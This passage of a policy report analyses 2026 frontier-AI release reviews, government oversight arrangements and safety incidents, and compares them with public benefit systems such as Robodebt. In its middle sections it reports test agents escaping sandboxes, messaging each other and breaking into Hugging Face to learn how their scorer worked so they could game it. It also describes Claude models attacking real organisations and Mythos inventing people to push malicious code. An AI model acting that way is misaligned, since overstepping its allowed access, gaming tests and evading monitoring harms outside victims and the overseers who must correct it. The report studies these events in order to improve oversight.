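### The charge of marketing

OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the restricted release as "fear-based marketing", Machine Herald reported. The charge has some basis. Calling a product too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise its power, and the same announcement listed the price partners would pay after their free credits ran out. Anthropic chose which flaws to describe, and most readers could not try the model themselves. The company also used the announcement to argue that the United States and its allies must keep their lead in AI, a policy that would benefit it.

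The best reply is that the flaws were real. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, who work outside Anthropic, fixed them. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, published a blog post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping its best model from most customers, and its system card includes the tests that the model failed. If OpenAI did restrict a similar model a month later, it evidently came to agree that doing so made sense.

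A warning can be both accurate and good for business, so the company's motives matter less than whether outsiders can check its claims. They could check the repaired flaws but not the thousands that Anthropic still had to keep secret.

### Biology: a warning that may have been too strong

A review can also overestimate a danger. This may have happened in 2025, when several companies added biology safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known biological or chemical weapons, but it applied the safeguards anyway.

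Anthropic's evidence came mostly from written work. Experts who questioned the model thought it was very good at combining published research but poor at judging which plans were feasible. In one trial, people who used the model wrote better laboratory instructions for a difficult task already described in published research. In another, people with biology doctorates tried to plan a catastrophic scenario, and all their plans had critical shortcomings. Experts who did the same exercise usually produced plans without such shortcomings. Anthropic compared the model's help with the tools people had in 2023, so part of the improvement may come from sources other than the newest model.

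None of this shows whether a novice could carry out the instructions. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends on practical skill learned by doing, and a model that answers examination questions well may not help people acquire it. Anthropic lists such skill among the things its tests cannot easily measure.

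The trial's finding of no significant difference is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Suppose the 153 people were split into two equal groups, and that 10% of novices would finish the tasks unaided and 20% with a model's help. By the usual statistical standard, the trial would miss that difference about six times in ten. The models tested were also considerably weaker than Mythos. The participants were novices, while Anthropic's system card also raises the concern that Mythos could save experts a lot of time.

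The companies were therefore probably too worried about what novices could do with the models of 2025, but adding the safeguards was still reasonable. Suppose blocking some biology questions wastes $50 million of legitimate researchers' time, and an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage. The safeguards are worth having if they reduce the chance of an attack by more than one in 20,000, and no trial of 153 people could rule out an effect that small.

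The problem with this argument is that it would justify safeguards on almost every new model. "We cannot rule it out" will be true until somebody runs larger trials with newer models. Until then, the warning does little to help a government tell a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

### Four arrangements with the US government

Between May and September 2026, the US government made or imposed four arrangements for dealing with powerful models, only one of which gave it a legal way to stop a company.

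| Arrangement | What it involves | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | A government centre tests models before and after release | The company |
| Executive Order 14409, June, and its August framework | The government examines a model for up to 30 days | The company, though the White House can press it to wait |
| Export controls, June | The government bars foreign nationals from using a model | The Commerce Department |
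| White House accord, September | Companies set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | The company |

The testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from its parent institute, NIST. Developers often give the centre versions with safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model can do rather than how often it refuses.

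The notice describes any improvements as voluntary and does not say how many evaluations led a company to change something. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the evaluations seem to have had little influence, although the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

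President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Security agencies were to develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers.

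The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not require licensing or advance clearance. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. The order also focuses on hacking, so it would presumably miss a model that flattered vulnerable users, as GPT-4o did.

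### The June shutdown

The government soon went beyond voluntary review. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, from a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming and that officials had not objected. Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards.

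At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Before release, the government and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way round them.

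Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own investigation, many weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. This shows only that the task was easy, not that those models were as capable as Mythos.

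If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a popular product over something customers could have done with a competitor's product. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government saw the matter differently. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work with the company "to address risks" and allowed it to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

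Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than the old one did. Anthropic wrote that the government's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public got this assessment from Anthropic rather than from the centre. Officials had told the centre that month to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

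Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wants that power to come from a law with a transparent, fair procedure based on technical facts. In return for a calmer relationship, it promised officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help them run tests.

### A request that was hard to refuse

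In late June the White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but said this was not its preferred way to release models. OpenAI had not judged GPT-5.6 to have crossed its critical threshold for hacking.

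The government ended the restriction within about two weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official then denied having given OpenAI a "green light", since companies need no such permission. That is legally correct, but the government had made the request while Anthropic's models were offline, and OpenAI could hardly have been sure that a refusal would have no consequences. The official's position also leaves it unclear who would be responsible if GPT-5.6 later caused serious harm. The government could say that it had never approved the model, and OpenAI could say that it had waited until the government was satisfied.

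### Secrecy and independence

The order required a framework for these reviews by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished it on time, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Just before a briefing for companies, even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that companies without an invitation might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had never read.

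*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, and that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Large companies that know the rules can prepare for them, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that don't. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

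Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to look safe, and a list of the systems each model can break into would help criminals. Neither reason applies to the names of the models tested, the length of each review, or whether the company fixed the problems the testers found. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a review. The Ombudsman's mistaken review of Robodebt did a lot of damage, but anyone could read it.

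The testing centre has also become less independent. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a report from November 2026, describes a small office without a permanent leader. The government fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration calls AI "super intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CNN reported a budget under $15 million and a staff of roughly 30.

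Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, three of the centre's senior officials were due to move there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that treating safety as a national security matter hides decisions the government should explain in public.

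The administration has given only partial answers. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were being moved closer to decision-makers because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This is plausible, since the centre's tests achieve little if nobody with power reads the results, and some outsiders told AP that the move could bring the centre more money and attention. Another official told CNN that the president's team was working closely together to balance innovation and security. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that the president had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

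### The September accord

On 29 September, after more reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and AP noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The White House set deadlines on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

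Outside auditors could help if they saw the same models and test results as the companies' own staff, but AP observed that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role is left for government testers if companies build their own evaluation systems and hire the evaluators. The government could check the auditors' work, as regulators do in some other industries, but the administration has not proposed this. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a danger can report it to the company, which then decides whether to release the model.

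## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: harm during testing, before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, would not have prevented the breach. Most of the damage came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, during the kind of test that companies run to decide which safeguards a release needs.

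### The test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks, each of which requires a model to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public models, to find out the most the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and meant them to work alone.

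Some of the tasks probably have no solution. Before the breach, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They began leaving messages for each other, got onto the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Others read the messages, called the plan unethical and left.

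OpenAI (2026) at first explained the attack as an attempt by the models to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that, within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

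### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring software flagged. Its staff shut the attacker out, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried out the attack but not whose system it was. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download.

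The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about strange activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. According to its technical report, also from August, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but, OpenAI reports, advised that the run did not have to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team took the service offline, repaired it and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

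The review had therefore found a serious problem two weeks before the breach, and the people who saw it could have had the run stopped. As with Robodebt, part of the finding did not reach those in charge. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that agents were communicating, although another team had seen it in May.

### The damage and the repairs

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took passwords and keys for several internal systems. They read a limited amount of private data and copied some of it into a public dataset. They also used login details left exposed online to access four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

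The breach could have done much more harm. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent issued every destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to cause harm could have used the same access to destroy data or plant malicious code.

Hugging Face fixed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused the training of its newest models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in late August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold and the company was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning in every training run and test that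 involves tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Before the breach, such monitors covered most of OpenAI employees' use of coding agents, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests. It calculates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the standard ChatGPT set-up. Customers therefore had protection that outsiders such as Hugging Face lacked during OpenAI's testing.

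### Similar incidents that summer

On 20 July, the day before it admitted to the breach, OpenAI disclosed a different failure. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

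Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed. A testing partner had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not need to escape, although Claude had been told that it had no connection. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with its fictional target of the same name and deleted some of the company's records.

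In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and found the incident only in August, so the evidence was in its records throughout the release review. CBS News titled a video about the disclosure "the fourth of its kind", but that count is correct only for Anthropic and too low for the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR study from May 2026 that had already documented 44 cases, across four companies, of agents acting against their users' intentions, including faked results and escapes from sandboxes.

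Government testers had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five. In the worst case, the model invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped everything within an hour of its first alert, but agents had been acting this way since 25 July. It admits that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment.

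Impossible or badly specified tasks contributed to several of these cases. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. Checking beforehand that a task can be solved would take little effort, and Anthropic now asks its partners to do so. These checks will not remove the danger, because some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed.

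### The argument that release is too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had made the general argument in January 2025. Testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Somebody could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, for which laboratories must take precautions long before there is a product to sell.

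Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, drew the same conclusion after the breach: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes this remark and his prediction that a smart misaligned model will do damage as early as training or internal tests.

The summer's events support METR's warning about unintended goals, though in each case the goal was only to pass a test. They are not evidence about theft or misuse by employees. METR also accepted that testing before release prevents many harms, such as criminals using a public model to hack, and wanted companies to keep testing.

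### Earlier checkpoints

METR recommended that companies test models for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before their staff start to use a model widely. It also wanted companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do, monitor internal use, secure models against theft and tell the public how they make these decisions.

Earlier testing alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the breach happened during the kind of test METR was asking for. Only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype, so a rule about widespread internal use might never have applied to it. The first signs of trouble came during training, in May. The monitoring that METR recommended would probably have helped more than another test.

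Timing a review is also difficult because the model keeps changing. OpenAI found that agents communicated without permission increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the prototype. An early review would have looked reassuring, and one near the end might have come after the first escape.

More checkpoints also mean more work. Suppose a company trains ten models a year for its own research and releases three of them. If a review takes 20 working days, reviewing the three releases takes one team 60 days. Reviewing all ten before internal use takes 200 days, and adding an equally long check halfway through training makes it 400, which is more than a year's work. The company would also have to let outsiders see its most secret projects or do the reviews itself.

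An earlier test can also miss the same things as a later one. Anthropic writes that its audits before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. When it later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

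Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that building a box that holds something much smarter than its builders is hard. OpenAI's sandbox failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's incidents would not have happened if its partner had disconnected the internet, so ordinary care would still prevent some harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check the sandbox before every evaluation, let the model try to break out under close supervision, and watch each run as it happens.

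### How long outside evaluators get

These precautions take time, which outside evaluators rarely have. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that companies and evaluators have published. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. These are some of them:

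| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
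| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most serious risks. None of these evaluations lasted that long, though GPT-5's came closest. AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank between November and February, but the table shows no steady decline overall, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024. Many companies publish no figures, and those that do may give evaluators more time than the rest.

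Short testing periods limit what evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research received Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release and declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much longer to develop suitable experiments. Declining was more honest than a hurried approval, but Anthropic released the model anyway.

Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

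### Dependence on goodwill

Evaluators have no right to see an unreleased model. Companies give them access voluntarily, so, as Lawrence Chan put it, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why evaluation periods are short and access is limited. A company can also choose not to give an evaluator any access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had not given Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it.

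METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is an example of this dependence. OpenAI invited the investigators in, gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' work, most with small gaps, and twice invited them back when they needed more data. They spent six days at the company and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the training runs in which the behaviour first appeared and OpenAI's own response, so they could not examine why staff let the June run continue, which is probably the most useful question for preventing another breach.

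The investigators wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with companies, that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls while drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. They had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

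Even a limited outside investigation is useful, because companies' first accounts of their own failures can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as mostly operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets believing they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation and concluded that Claude had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic has since given METR broader terms than OpenAI did. The eight-week agreement can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search their training data.

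### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

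Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company may reasonably restrict what its staff tell an outside body about unreleased models, even if it works with that body. But if employees are unsure what they may share, it is safest for them to say less. METR's investigators had found it helpful to talk to nine OpenAI researchers in August, and they would need similar conversations after another incident.

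## Which features of public benefit systems limit the lessons for general-purpose models

A welfare scoring system produces one number about one applicant, while a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task. Seven features of public benefit systems could keep their lessons from applying to models like GPT-4o or Claude Mythos, though some matter much less than they seem to.

### An answer to check against

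An office with one fixed task can run a new tool on old cases and count its mistakes before using it on anyone. If Australia's Department of Human Services had run Robodebt's averaging rule on a few hundred files with real pay records, it would have seen the false debts. Most requests to a chatbot have no known correct answer to check against, so this lesson seems not to transfer to general-purpose models.

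Benefits offices usually check a model's predictions against an earlier official's opinion. The Dutch childcare model presumably learned from cases in which officials had wrongly cut benefits. Amsterdam admitted that whether a case was "worth investigating" was partly a matter of interpretation. Allegheny's tool predicts what a judge will decide rather than whether a child is in danger.

Suppose an office has 500 old applications from each of two groups, and 50 in each group contain errors. Officials found all 100, but they also marked 25 correct applications from the second group as wrong because the office had lost the documents. A model that copies their decisions will flag 50 applications from the first group and 75 from the second. It wrongly flags 25 of the 450 correct applications from the second group, about 6%, and none from the first, but a test against the old decisions would show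 no mistakes and no bias.

Robodebt was easier to check because employers' pay records did not depend on the department's opinion. Some tests of general-purpose models have equally firm answers. In a hacking test, for example, an attack either works or it doesn't, so a developer can probably measure hacking skill more reliably than a city can measure fraud. The objection is therefore stronger for advice, summaries and conversation than for skills with a definite result.

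### Relins and Birks on policing

Relins and Birks (2026) make the fullest argument that narrow and general-purpose systems need different review, in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Using policing as their main case, they argue that developers could check four things in narrow tools, such as face matching or risk scores, but mostly cannot check them in general-purpose models.

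The developer of a narrow tool has to define a correct answer before training can start, so measuring errors is part of building it. A general-purpose model may be asked to summarize a witness statement, and that summary has no single correct version. It can mislead by leaving out the fact that mattered, even if every sentence is true. Automatic tests can also overstate quality. In a 2025 study, AI-written code that passed such tests was often unfit for use.

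Bias in a score appears as a difference in error rates between groups, whereas a model's prose can be biased by calling one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Finding this kind of bias means reading many texts closely. Relins and Birks also cite research on models that passed direct tests for prejudice but linked race with crime and weapons in indirect tests. Any such finding applies to one version of a model and may not hold for the next.

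Analysts can work out which facts raised a risk score. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, but experiments have found that these explanations often do not match what produced the answer.

For a related reason, accountability suffers when a system writes a full analysis instead of producing a score. An official who receives a score knows where the system's part ends and adds information the system lacked. An officer who receives a finished analysis can find an error in it only by already knowing the right analysis or by redoing the work, in which case the tool has saved no time. Relins and Birks point to a study of nearly 77,000 people in which methods that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

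One argument is that general-purpose models make these problems worse because they are easier to apply to new tasks. Building a narrow tool takes data, money and specialists, and the process forces its builders to face these questions. Applying a general-purpose model to a new task takes only a written instruction, so checking becomes optional.

Relins and Birks use the example of a police incident report summary. Summarizing a report looks like low-risk office work until a supervisor relies on the summary to decide whether a child needs protection. A missing detail could leave the child in danger, and an invented one could send officials to the home of a family that did nothing wrong. They therefore doubt that police can reserve strict review for "high-stakes" uses, since nobody knows in advance which summaries will inform serious decisions.

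They recommend that police stop using general-purpose models operationally until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks and gathered enough evidence with them. An independent body would decide when the evidence is sufficient. It could authorise a use, order new tests when a model changes and suspend permission. They also want police to choose a narrow tool where one would do the job.

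### Replies to the case for a pause

Relins and Birks describe the checks that narrow tools make possible, but public bodies usually do less. Rotterdam and the French family benefits agency never ran a bias test on their scores, and many American vendors gave public buyers no performance results. Robodebt's rule was simple enough to check by hand. Relins and Birks concede that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, which weakens their contrast with general-purpose models more than they acknowledge.

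A police force could also test a general-purpose model on one task at a time. For example, it could take 400 closed incident reports and ask experienced officers to list the five facts in each that a supervisor would need. It could then count how many of the 2,000 facts the model's summaries leave out, and how many the officers' own summaries left out. To look for bias, it could change only the ethnicity in each report, run the model again and ask readers who do not know about the change to compare the wording. Relins and Birks argue that a tool built on a general-purpose model remains general however narrowly it is packaged. They are right that hidden biases come with the model, but this test would still show whether the summaries are good enough for that purpose.

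OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT conversations supports the same reply because it measured some failures in open-ended text. However, a police force could not easily repeat that work.

The argument about human checking holds for false statements in a summary but much less for omissions. If each statement comes with a page reference, an officer can confirm ten statements from a 60-page file in a few minutes. To find out what the summary omitted, the officer still has to read all 60 pages.

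The pause also has a drawback that they only partly acknowledge. They accept that narrow tools will often be unavailable, which leaves an overworked officer to write the summary, and few forces have probably measured how often those summaries go wrong. They also report that much of the uptake comes from staff who start using AI on their own, and a pause on official tools might push more staff towards unofficial ones.

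Relins and Birks write that each deployment must produce its own evidence under operational conditions, but they also want to stop operational deployment until that evidence exists. Their proposal works only if the pause allows controlled trials like the one in Larimer County, Colorado. A similar trial of AI summaries would measure outcomes for the people described, so it would not need a definition of the perfect summary.

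These replies don't refute their best argument, which is that once an agency has promised savings and its staff depend on a tool, it is hard to act on a bad result, as Robodebt showed. That is a good reason to require a trial before a police force adopts AI summaries for child protection, but a weaker reason to stop it from using the same model to reword a press release.

### People with records, and people who cannot leave

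A benefits agency knows who its applicants are, so it can draw a random sample, compare groups and find out what happened to people later. A developer knows much less about its users, but it knows what they ask, so OpenAI could test new models on old conversations.

Developers of general-purpose models mostly lack data on outcomes. The Colorado researchers could follow children through hospital records, while OpenAI does not normally learn whether a user stopped taking medication. Raman and colleagues suggest dividing the work between developers and the companies that build products on their models. Developers would disclose whom they supply, or at least enough for outside researchers to study the effects, and the companies would test the model on their own users. This would help, except with models that anyone can download and run privately, because the developer sees neither requests nor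 outcomes. These differences therefore strongly limit the lessons about tracking harm but only weakly limit those about realistic testing.

Benefit recipients also could not switch to another provider, whereas unhappy ChatGPT users can stop using it. Most of the damage in the Dutch and Australian scandals came from the state's power to demand money from recipients, which ChatGPT does not have. A review that examined only the model or the formula would therefore have missed much of the danger.

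Users of a general-purpose model can usually stop using it, unlike people assessed by a public benefit system, but this does not always protect people from harm. The users most at risk from GPT-4o's flattery liked it and came back. OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. The difference disappears once a public body starts using a general-purpose model, because a person described in a police summary, for example, cannot opt out. Reviewers should still ask what will happen to people after the model gives its answer.

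### Records that outsiders can demand

Almost everything known about Robodebt's review comes from inquiries that could compel evidence. Campaigners could read the decree behind SyRI and take the Dutch state to court, and Bagchi could ask cities for their assessments. Anthropic, however, is not subject to freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders learn about a company's review mainly from what the company publishes, what employees tell journalists and, eventually, what lawsuits reveal.

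Robodebt looks worse than the GPT-4o update partly because investigators could read the officials' emails, which is a strong objection to comparing the two records.

The difference in legal duties is a weaker objection to the lessons themselves, because such duties often failed to produce honest review, as the Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt showed. European regulators now have a stronger tool against developers than the Ombudsman seems to have had, though they still have to know what to ask for. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the European Commission can formally request information and fine a developer for incomplete or misleading replies. It sent its first requests in late August 2026, some of them about independent testing and monitoring after release.

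### Mistakes that somebody can put right

A wrong benefit decision harms one household, and the state can often repay the money. A small pilot is therefore defensible because a city can count the wrong decisions and correct them, although repayment can't make up for a suicide or a lost home.

Harm from flattery also falls on individuals, and OpenAI could withdraw the update far faster than Australia could refund the welfare debts it had collected. For this kind of harm, the case for a pilot applies to general-purpose models too, provided that the company measures the harm and not just users' approval.

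The lessons from trials of public benefit systems do not carry over to rare catastrophes. If one user in 100 million would use a new model to carry out a mass attack, a trial with 8 million users would have about an 8% chance of including such a person, while a release to 800 million users would be expected to include eight. Even if the trial did reveal the danger, it would do so only because someone had carried out an attack. Trials are therefore not an adequate safeguard against this kind of harm, and developers need tests that measure a model's dangerous capabilities without giving anyone the chance to use them for harm.

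### Scores that cannot recognise a test

Smart Check would have given an application the same score in a test before deployment as in real use. Reviewers of recent general-purpose models cannot rely on this consistency, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness).

The difference is serious for tests of honesty or restraint, but it matters less when a model succeeds at a dangerous task, because success shows that the model has the ability.

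Public agencies have a milder version of the same problem, though, because the people around a score can change their behaviour. Officials may check cases more carefully when they know evaluators are watching, and some Allegheny screeners reran the score with slightly different details to see what changed it.

### Rivals

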